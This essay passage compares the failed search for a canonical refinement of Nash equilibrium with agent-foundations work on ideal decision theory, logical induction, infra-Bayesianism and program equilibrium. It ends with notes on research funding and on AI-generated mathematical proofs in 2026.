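- The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code. Humans cannot, so how should they judge whether their decisions are correlated with other people's?
- It remains unclear how to define what would follow from a decision, and whether any definition leads to sensible choices.

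Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to how philosophy makes progress. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still lists decision theory among the neglected problems in AI risk.

The prison sentences can illustrate the fourth item. Suppose 90% of a population is updateless and 10% is causal, nobody can tell who is which, and people meet in random pairs. Causal agents always confess. The updateless agents know that they will all reason alike, so they compare two policies. If they all stay silent, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years in prison. If they all confess, each serves 5 years, so they stay silent. A causal agent then expects only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. Causal agents also do better with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, but the gap is smaller, with $901,000 for a causal agent and $900,000 for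 an updateless one.

The payoffs here depend only on what people do, so the example meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness, which excludes problems that reward or punish agents for how they decide. It weakens one of their main arguments, that causal theory fails by its own standard because a causal agent would want to stop being one. A causal agent in this population would not want to change. If more successful types became more common, causal agents would spread until they made up 4/9 of the population. At that point the updateless agents would no longer gain by staying silent, and everyone would serve 5 years.

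The advantage comes partly from being different without anyone noticing, rather than from causal theory itself, since any agent who confessed while the majority stayed silent would gain. But if an updateless agent with slightly different code also counts as different, she may confess too, and cooperation then needs agents who are nearly identical.

### Logical induction

Dai's theory and functional theory both need an account of uncertainty about mathematics, which standard probability theory does not supply. A true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as confident of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead idealises a reasoner that has not yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

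"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose the reasoner gives probabilities of 50% and 70% to two claims that cannot both be true. A trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. The logical induction criterion requires that no trading strategy that a computer can generate efficiently (in polynomial time) earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets the criterion can make such mistakes for a while, but cannot keep making them in a pattern that such a trader could exploit.

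The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that, for any process that gradually proves statements, some computable sequence of probabilities meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the beliefs of a reasoner that meets the criterion become consistent in the limit, and that it learns to give about 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 7 if it has no efficient way to calculate the digit. It also learns what its own beliefs are without paradox. Theorists had proposed many of these properties separately over decades, so deriving them from one condition is a success.

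However, the criterion does not single out one reasoner. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a reasoner meets it, so it does not constrain what an ideal reasoner believes today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes resources, its guarantees hold only eventually or in the limit, and it does not make decisions, including decisions about what to think about next.

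### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian learning has another idealisation built in. Its best guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is impossible if the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, allows a hypothesis to describe the world only partly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the basic object, a set Ψ of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b. The value of a plan with payoff f is its value under the least favourable evaluator:

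E_Ψ(f) = min over (λ, μ, b) in Ψ of λE_μ(f) + b.

For example, suppose a bet pays $10 if some event occurs, and the agent knows only that its probability is between 20% and 60%. The agent can take the bet or a certain $3. A Bayesian who settles on 40% values the bet at $4 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at $2 and takes the $3. With a lower limit of 35%, she would have taken the bet, so her choice depends on which possibilities she admits, just as a Bayesian's depends on her prior.

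After an observation, the agent adds to the constant b the value of the branches that did not happen, so that her later choices agree with her original plan. Similarly, an updateless agent in the counterfactual mugging still counts the heads branch after the coin lands tails. If every set contains a single evaluator, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Most results so far are theoretical and cover the update rule, its consistency over time, and conditions under which an agent can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved limits on how much such an agent loses while learning which of several options is best. She left open when an efficient algorithm exists and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) continues the work on efficiency.

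Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In an environment with unknown probabilities, it lost less in the worst case, relative to the best policy, than standard agents did. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It shows that the mathematics can run on a computer, but an agent that could act in an open world remains far off.

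### What coherence theorems show

Many arguments for a canonical agent rely on coherence theorems, which derive expected-utility maximisation from simpler requirements. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, if an agent can compare any two options (completeness), never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity), and meets two further conditions on gambles, then her choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. A related argument is that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. If she starts with B, she would pay a cent to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B, leaving her with B again and three cents less.

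Critics object that the theorems apply only to agents who already meet the requirements, and that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting all of them. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome with $100 to the same holiday without the money, but has no settled preference between either one and a holiday in Oslo. She might swap Rome with $100 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the money. To avoid this, she needs only a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already given up. She can follow this rule without deciding how Oslo compares with Rome, so she does not maximise the expected value of any single utility function.

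The theorems would leave much undecided even if everyone accepted the requirements. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential, causal and functional agents all maximise expected utility, but differ in how they calculate the probability of an outcome given an action. Coherence therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should take one box or two. Schwarz also doubts that the theorem Yudkowsky and Soares cite for their own theory applies to it, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities, and an agent that imagines a mathematical impossibility may not have them.

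### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the search's underlying assumption, calling it realism about rationality. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness but cannot formalize it in the same way, because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its environment. Ngo thought that people who expected to find an ideal decision theory were treating intelligence like momentum, and suspected that it was more like fitness. He cited the messiness of human minds and neural networks, but said he was mainly explaining his view rather than trying to prove it.

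Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that this hardly affected the case for his work. Fitness is messy, yet biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution. In his view, agent foundations researchers had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian theory and were trying to make it more realistic. He gave the example of logical induction, which replaces a reasoner that knows all of mathematics with one that can run on a computer.

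Ngo restated his objection in 2020. He accepted that it was worth understanding the nature of intelligence, as distinct from how it functions, but doubted the value of studying it through its extreme case. He argued that "perfect fitness" is meaningless even though some organisms are fitter than others, and that "perfect rationality" might be equally empty. If so, researchers would do better to start with minds that exist. Demski partly agreed about the extreme case, but still thought idealised theories were a useful place to start.

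Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, framed the disagreement as one about how a theory of rationality could be used. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because the theory of logic gates makes almost exact predictions, so errors don't accumulate from one layer to the next. Shah expected any theory of rationality to be too imprecise for this. It might help with questions one layer up, but would help little with machine-learning systems several layers away. Daniel Filan answered that people have built productive companies and governments on much looser theories, and that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Demski added that a good security argument depends more on having a few very likely assumptions than on exact predictions. Shah replied that the assumptions must be true of the system that people actually build, and that an imprecise theory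 makes this hard to check.

Demski's position separates agent foundations from the search for a canonical agent. A theory that explained agency the way evolution explains organisms could help with safety even if there were no single ideal for agents to approach. In that case, however, people could infer much less about systems that nobody has built yet from theorems about an ideal agent.

### Can the work proceed without experiments?

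In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended the field's methods. He studies powerful agents, which do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test. He argued that existing AI models are useful for other kinds of safety research but do not show the behaviour he wants to understand. He believes that researchers already have the information they need about agents and only need to understand it. He models this approach on the theory of computation, which Alan Turing set out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Later theorists worked out much of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

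In the longest critical reply, a reader from outside AI safety called this a selection effect, because people remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that never did. Computation may be unusual in having a neat definition. The critic also argued that humans and current AI models are both partly agents, so a theory of agency should make testable predictions about them, and that researchers don't know how far the systems they worry about will behave like agents. Another reader noted that Turing had been solving a problem in pure mathematics, which makes Altair's example less like his own work.

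The strongest supporting reply listed ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an irregular crystal. Most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate does not count against theory in particular, and the rare successes have been very valuable. The critic answered that scientists came to trust many of these ideas only after testing them. Both points can be true, because the list supports starting without experiments, while the critic's answer is about how researchers find out whether they were right.

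Altair accepted that much. He said he constantly checks his assumptions against what he knows of reality, and will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years, he did not yet have one. Another researcher gave a small example of a test. He had used an idealised theory of learning to predict that language models without special training would do reasonably well at predicting data from a mathematically defined universal distribution. He reported that they apparently do, though he called the evidence very loose.

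Ngo said in the same discussion that his view had changed dramatically. He now endorsed something close to the realism he had criticised, and thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

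## How well does the comparison between the two programmes hold?

The refinement programme can help settle whether Ngo's realism is justified only if the search for a canonical agent shares the features that caused the refinement programme trouble. Both fields advance by counterexample, both have produced theories whose answers depend on how someone describes a problem, and both must work out what would follow from an action that nobody will take. Researchers in agent foundations have drawn parts of this comparison. Parallels given without a named author are inferences from the two literatures.

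### Progress by counterexample

In the LessWrong discussion *Which decision theory should we use?*, one participant explained the many new theories as attempts to handle cases that causal decision theory gets wrong, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) similarly argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that two standard formulations of decision theory could not describe an ideal procedure for AI systems to approximate. Selten and Myerson had also started from cases where an accepted definition gave a bad answer.

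The participant doubted that this process could end with a single best theory. If theories A and B differ, they recommend different actions in some situation. Suppose Omega, the reliable predictor, simulates an agent in that situation and then lets her take one of two envelopes. One always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if she chose B's action in the simulation, and is otherwise empty. Followers of B can get $1,000,000 and followers of A at most $1,000. Anyone can construct such an offer against any theory, so one theory can be better than another only for a given class of problems. The argument is weaker against an updateless agent, who would choose B's action from the start if she thought the offer likely enough. But then theorists have to decide which situations an agent should expect, and the participant had never seen anyone address that explicitly.

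A counterexample is decisive only if people agree about the right answer. Game theorists agreed about the threat game and disagreed about van Damme's game with an outside option. Decision theorists agree that an agent should not take $5 when she could have $10, but disagree about whether she should pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. This choice is harder to formalize than it looks. The LessWrong article *5-and-10* informally describes how the agent can go wrong. She knows that she always chooses the larger sum, so she reasons that if she took the $5, it would have to be more than the $10. She therefore takes the $5.

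Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that a precisely defined agent can make the same mistake. Their agent is a program that has access to its own code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program then goes wrong in four steps:

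1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the program finds a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the program does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program's proof system can establish this.
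4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Extra time does not help, since the program needs plenty of time to make the mistake in the first place.

Conditional probabilities lead to a similar difficulty. The probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the $10 is the probability of both happening, divided by the probability that she takes the $10. If she is certain that she won't, this is 0/0. Bayes' rule fails in the same way after an unexpected move in a game. According to Siniscalchi (2020), possibly the most important difference between solution concepts is what they assume about beliefs off the equilibrium path.

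The threat game contains a similar self-protecting belief. Player 1 takes because he expects Player 2 to answer a pass with Right, and taking prevents him from testing that expectation. In 1993 Fudenberg and Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium to cover play that rests on such untested beliefs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how logical induction can also sustain them. A trader can bet that some action would turn out badly if the agent took it. If the bets persuade the agent not to take it, they are never settled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

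### Exploration and trembles

Both fields tried the same remedy. In epsilon-exploration, an agent takes every action with some small probability, without being able to predict when. Taking the $10 then no longer has probability zero, and after enough rounds the agent learns that it yields $10. The forum post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* makes the link to Selten explicit when it calls exploration a hack and argues that good decisions should not require a "trembling hand".

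The remedy also has similar weaknesses in both fields. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that she will take the left path. She reasons that she would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits, in which case she would be insane and much else would go wrong. She therefore always goes left, for a bad reason. Her mistake resembles that of a player who treats any surprising move as evidence of irrationality.

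In another example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so she learns from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if her policy were to steal, she would not get the job. Game theorists faced the same distinction when they disagreed about whether to interpret a deviation as a slip or a deliberate choice.

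However, the two problems differ in whether the right answer is clear. When Player 1 unexpectedly goes in, Player 2 has to guess what Player 1 intended, and several guesses are reasonable. The five-and-ten problem involves no other player, and $10 is clearly the right answer. Researchers lack a general method that reliably finds it, but they may discover one without settling a dispute about what is rational.

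Demski and Garrabrant consider whether the problem arises only from how people set it up. A designer can place different agents in the same situation and compare what they get, but an agent inside the situation cannot observe how her payoff depends on her choice. They ask whether there are any "correct" answers about untaken actions. But people have no trouble taking the $10, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something theorists do not yet understand.

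### When the description changes the answer

Invariance requires equivalent descriptions of a game to have the same solution, and several refinements violate it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar failure. Suppose their program tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about what both actions would earn. It takes the $10, because the true statement has a very short proof. But if someone rewrites the rest of the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the shortest proof may be spurious, and the choice can change.

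Selten and others did not regard such dependence as a fault in a refinement, but nobody thinks complicated code is a reason to prefer $5. The requirement is therefore easy to justify in this case, although it is hard to meet.

### Does a better decision theory leave only one equilibrium?

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* notes that when all players have the same payoffs and use updateless decision theory (UDT), they reach an equilibrium with the highest possible expected payoff. The argument extends to some games with different payoffs, namely those where the players can jointly guarantee everyone's best result. This should include the stag hunt, where UDT would recommend Stag. But that recommendation amounts to payoff dominance, so Stag is still risky for a hunter who doubts that the other reasons this way. The argument does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma.

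Players can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can read each other's plans. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With Nash's original payoffs, they cooperate and get 1 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most −1, so neither can gain by switching. The pair of programs is therefore a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

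Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria using the same device can produce any payoffs that players can reach with independent strategies, provided that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the most a player can get when everyone else tries to keep their payoff as low as possible. The programs carry out the agreed strategies if they all match, and punish anyone whose program differs.

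In Nash's game the minimax payoff is −1. Suppose the programs make Player 1 always cooperate and Player 2 cooperate 90% of the time. Player 1 expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 and Player 2 expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Both payoffs are above −1, so this arrangement is an equilibrium too, and so is mutual defection. The game has infinitely many equilibria when the programs can read each other's code, but only one when they can't.

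Matching programs are also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if two people write the same program slightly differently, their programs will defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a more robust program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating further, and the others copy it.

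Another program cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and by a version of Löb's theorem, this means such a proof exists. The same kind of reasoning leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take $5 instead of $10.

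None of these programs determines which equilibrium players will reach. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that even when cooperative equilibria exist, theorists have to explain how players coordinate on them. Like evolutionary game theorists before them, they use a model in which more successful programs spread. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that could learn more about each other ended up cooperating more. But Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms usually reach mutual defection even when the players choose programs. Oesterheld says on the podcast AXRP that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often bring more equilibria, which typically makes it harder to explain which one players will reach.

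### DiGiovanni and Demski on bargaining

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes bargaining problems, where agents prefer different outcomes, from cases where they agree on the outcome they want. Conditional programs can solve the cases where agents agree. Bargaining is harder, as the game of Chicken illustrates. In this game, each of two agents can dare or swerve. If only one dares, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if both dare, they get nothing.

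An updateless agent does not let her choice depend on what the other agent demands, because an agent who waits to find out can only give in. When two such agents meet, both choose blindly, which DiGiovanni says puts them back in ordinary Chicken. With these payoffs, daring is better for an agent who thinks the other will swerve with probability above 1/2. If both think this, both dare and get nothing. This can happen even if they use the same decision theory, because they may start with different beliefs or model the situation differently.

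One reader objected that an agent might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent refuses high demands, or might expect most agents to accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same reasoning, since the others will see the commitment and give in. He also doubted that AI systems would converge on a single "right answer" to decision theory.

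Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* had already identified the problem in 2019. An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. This works well against ordinary agents, but two updateless agents race to commit on as little information as possible. A reader concluded that games with several players have no best player, because the best choice depends on who else is playing.

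Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but thought this was a bad way to think about game theory. Nash equilibrium assumes that players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when a game has several. He therefore attributed the lack of a unique answer partly to this assumption. He wanted an account of games as satisfying as the one for a single agent, who has a best choice given her uncertainty about her environment. He aimed for desirable properties such as better coordination, and did not insist on a single best strategy.

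Demski's diagnosis is convincing, but game theorists have already tried part of his solution. When Bernheim and Pearce dropped the assumption that players anticipate each other correctly, more outcomes became possible, not fewer. Something has to replace that assumption. Demski suggests learning from repeated play, but acknowledges that repetition creates a large selection problem of its own.

According to a commenter in the earlier LessWrong discussion, the difficulty persists because probably no decision theory for a single player would lead to equilibrium in every game if all players adopted it. Choosing among equilibria is a form of bargaining, and the answer often depends on facts outside the game. The two programmes are most alike here, because Harsanyi and Selten were trying to choose among equilibria without using such facts.

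### What a designer can do

Economists often have to predict what strangers will do, while an AI designer decides how an agent behaves. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a theorist who only wants to predict may be content with a list of all equilibria, but a designer needs to bring the agents to one good equilibrium. If the same company builds both agents in a stag hunt, it can program both to hunt stag without a theory of what rational hunters would do.

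This advantage disappears when two companies build the agents separately, because the companies then have to coordinate. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each agent might follow an equilibrium that slightly favours its own side, and that the combination might be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They also observe that program equilibrium requires the designers to be rational and avoids the question of how the agents themselves should reason.

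Many questions in agent foundations concern only one agent, so they don't depend on several agents forming matching expectations. Even when an agent has to coordinate with herself, as in Dai's example with the simulated coin toss, she can choose her whole policy at once. Philosophers still argue about Newcomb's problem, so having only one agent doesn't guarantee agreement, but it removes one major source of multiple answers.

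A safety argument may also require less than a canonical agent. The theorems about logical induction hold for every reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion, and more than one reasoner can meet it. A proof that all agents with some property avoid a certain kind of harm would likewise be useful even if the property fell far short of ideal rationality. Engineers would need to ensure that their system had the property, since they could not rely on capable systems to acquire it on their own.

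### Computability and bargaining as precedents

The theory of computation, which Altair takes as the model for his own work, is a strong counterexample to pessimism about formalizing informal ideas. In 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post published separate accounts of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Church used a notation in which calculation means substituting expressions into one another. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of instructions. Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking them or erasing the marks according to a fixed list of directions.

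The definitions look different, but mathematicians proved that they cover exactly the same functions. A Turing machine can carry out Church's substitutions one at a time, and Church's notation can represent each step of a Turing machine, so each can calculate whatever the other can. The same is true of Post's method. No proof can show that a formal definition matches an informal idea, but such different approaches would be unlikely to agree by accident.

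Refinements of Nash equilibrium do not agree with one another the way definitions of computation do. In the outside-option game, proper equilibrium allows Player 1 to stay out and strategic stability does not, so they are different concepts. Decision theories also give different answers to the same problem, so in this respect they look more like refinements than like definitions of computation. Logical induction looks more promising, because a single criterion implies many properties that theorists had proposed separately, but the criterion itself did not come from several independent lines of work. Game theory did have a modest success of that kind, when different assumptions led to the same result, Dekel and Fudenberg's deletion procedure.

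Bargaining theory falls between these cases. In 1950 Nash considered two people who can agree on any of a set of payoffs, or get a fixed disagreement payoff if they fail to agree. He proposed four axioms:

- The agreement leaves no way to make one person better off without making the other worse off.
- If the situation is symmetric, both get the same.
- Changing the units or zero point of a person's payoffs does not affect the agreement.
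- If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with a monotonicity requirement. Roughly, a person should not lose when the possible agreements expand in their favour. The new axioms also allow only one rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could hope for.

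Suppose two players can divide $10, get nothing if they disagree, and value every dollar equally. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give them $5 each. Now suppose Player 2 cannot receive more than $5. Under Nash's rule they still get $5 each, since that division remains available. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Player 1 gets twice as much as Player 2, about $6.67 against $3.33, because Player 1 could get at most $10 and Player 2 at most $5.

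Each set of axioms gives a unique answer. Theorists still have to choose between the sets, but they know exactly which axiom they disagree about. The choice also matters to DiGiovanni's problem. If Player 1 insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's division and Player 2 insists on Nash's, they demand $6.67 and $5 of the available $10, so both get nothing even though each is committed to a principled idea of fairness.

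### How much can one case show?

In the refinement programme, talented mathematicians worked on ideal rationality for decades, with precise definitions and many correct theorems, and still did not agree on an answer. This one case refutes the claim that such work always leads to agreement, but it cannot show how often such searches fail. It also does not show that agent foundations will fail, since the two fields share only some of their problems.

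People also tend to choose precedents whose outcomes they already know, so a sceptic can cite refinements and an optimist can cite computability. Altair's critic complained that people remember only the successful theories, but choosing a famous disappointment is selective in the same way. A fairer test would be to fix a rule in advance, such as including every major attempt to formalize an informal concept within a given period, and then count how many led to an agreed definition. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a major attempt and as agreement.

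A shared cause supports the comparison better than a general resemblance does. Refinements multiplied largely because rationality does not settle what players should believe about each other. Two AI systems that bargain without knowing each other's commitments face the same difficulty, so the history of refinements is a serious warning for work on that problem. It is much less relevant to the five-and-ten problem, where the agent has no one else to predict.

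## What does the precedent suggest about choosing problems and expecting results?

The precedent can help researchers choose problems, because some work on ideal rationality held up well and some led to disputes that nobody could settle. But one precedent is too little evidence to estimate how likely they are to find a canonical agent. The rules below are inferences from particular episodes, and each faces a serious objection.

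### Rules for choosing problems

Researchers who propose a definition should say in advance what would count against it. No example could settle van Damme's dispute with Hillas and Kohlberg about outside options, because he was asking which outcomes are plausible and they were asking which are self-enforcing. Yudkowsky and Soares had said which problems count as a fair test, so Dai could present evidence against their theory by describing a population in which causal agents do better.

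The best objection to listing requirements in advance is that people exploring a confusing subject don't yet know which ones matter, so a list fixed too early may exclude the right answer. Kohlberg and Mertens, for instance, dropped the requirement that a solution be a single equilibrium, but only after proving that it conflicted with others they cared about more. Researchers can still revise the list, as long as everyone can see what they changed and why.

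Results that hold under every serious candidate are also safer to pursue. All the main refinements exclude the empty threat in the threat game, so economists can rely on that conclusion without choosing a refinement. Similarly, the rival decision theories agree about ordinary choices, where nobody predicts the agent and her action is evidence only of its own effects. A safety result for such situations would hold whichever theory turned out to be right. But results of this kind tend to be weak. Dekel and Fudenberg's deletion procedure follows from several different sets of assumptions, yet it often excludes very little. Decision theories also disagree about situations such as two AI systems bargaining after reading each other's code, and a developer cannot always keep a system out of them.

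Impossibility theorems deserve more credit than they usually get. Kohlberg and Mertens's proof explained two decades of counterexamples better than another definition could have. A comparable theorem in agent foundations might show that no decision procedure can both resist threats and avoid damaging conflict with similar agents. Such a theorem can be useful even if it is open to the usual objection, that it is only as strong as its least convincing assumption. Norde and his colleagues proved that no Nash equilibrium can be discarded, under assumptions that included a consistency requirement. Theorists had good reason to reject that requirement and kept working on refinements, but the theorem showed them what they had to reject.

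Another rule is to design a concept for a particular use. Economists have used sequential equilibrium more than strategic stability, even though strategic stability has stronger axiomatic support. A researcher in agent foundations could write out a safety argument first and then work out what it requires of a definition. For instance, showing that an AI system will not rewrite its own decision procedure requires a condition under which the system endorses its later choices, which may be much less than a full theory of rational choice. However, uses are hard to foresee, since even sequential equilibrium filled a gap that Selten had exposed in a purely abstract paper. The rule therefore works better for deciding which definitions to develop at length than for deciding which to explore.

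Finally, researchers should notice when a new definition only fixes an earlier one's failures on known examples. The later tests for signalling games, for example, were generally no better than the earlier ones at predicting play in experiments. The hardest case for this rule is Mertens's 1989 definition, which looked like an ad hoc repair of stable sets until Govindan and Wilson derived it from simpler principles in 2012. Applying the rule strictly in 1990 would have discouraged that definition. Researchers should therefore respond to a repair by asking for independent support, which can take a long time to find.

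### A payoff calculation

These rules help to choose among theoretical problems. Whether to work on any of them depends partly on what remains if the main goal proves unreachable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a successful account of ideal agency would be worth 100, that partial results would be worth 5, and that the same effort spent on other safety research would be worth 12. If p is the chance of full success and the work otherwise yields partial results, it pays when

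100p + 5(1 − p) > 12,

which means that p must exceed 7/95, or about 7.4%. If partial results are worth 10 instead of 5, p need only exceed 2/90, or about 2.2%. If they are worth more than 12, the work pays even when full success is impossible.

The refinement history is most informative about the value of partial results. The search for a unique rational prediction failed, but it still gave economists subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium. The history is much less informative about p. A single search has a 98% chance of failing if such searches succeed 2% of the time, and an 80% chance if they succeed 20% of the time. One failure therefore barely helps to tell these rates apart, although they lie on opposite sides of both thresholds.

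Partial results may also be less useful in AI safety than they were in economics. Economists could use a refinement as soon as they learned it, but a theorem about ideal agents reduces risk only if it affects what developers do. Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, wrote in its launch announcement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Returns also diminished in game theory, so the average value of the field's partial results probably overstates what another year of similar work would add.

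### Where the effort is going in 2026

MIRI, where much of agent foundations began, shifted its focus from technical research to policy and public communication in 2024. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists Abram Demski's August 2024 post, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

Demski and several other theorists now work at Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, founded it. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has awarded Resolution $160 million, made up of a $108 million base grant and $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

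Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". The hope is that any one success would give people more confidence, before they train a superintelligent system, that it will behave well. The chance of at least one success depends on how much risk the bets share. Ten independent bets with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Suppose instead that all ten need AI to speed up research in time, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that each bet then independently has a 10% chance. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 33%. Resolution relies heavily on automating research, and acknowledges that automation may not work in time.

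Most of the portfolio does not depend on a canonical agent. One aim is to prove that methods such as debate lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions about training, without trying to prove this for neural networks. The launch announcement also notes that a debate protocol is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training never reaches them. Game theorists had early evidence of this problem from Brandts and Holt's experiments, where the equilibrium people reached depended on how they adjusted from round to round.

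In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduces a team that is continuing the search for a general theory of agents. Its members are Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and it continues the MIRI tradition of research. Current projects concern how minds form concepts, what makes trust and authority legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen doubts that this work, or most AI safety work, will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally thinks that delaying or stopping the race to build it is more important. The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen is unsure how much this will help.

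### What changes when proofs are cheap?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an AI model had written on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. They put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

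A shortage of proofs was not the main reason the refinement programme failed to converge, and cheap proofs might have made convergence harder. If an existence proof costs a few hundred dollars, it no longer shows that a definition deserves attention, and rival definitions could multiply faster than they did in the 1980s.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could also shorten a search of this kind. Kreps and Ramey refuted Kreps and Wilson's claim about consistent beliefs five years after it was made, and Govindan and Wilson's theorem for two-player games came 26 years after Kohlberg and Mertens's list of requirements. With a model that quickly found counterexamples and conflicts between requirements, theorists would have known much sooner what they were choosing between. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, 78 are counterexamples.

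But a checked proof can still contain the wrong definition. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, describes how someone might misstate Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the claim is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it accepts the statement. In OpenAI's release, the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, the code proves one of the corollaries instead.

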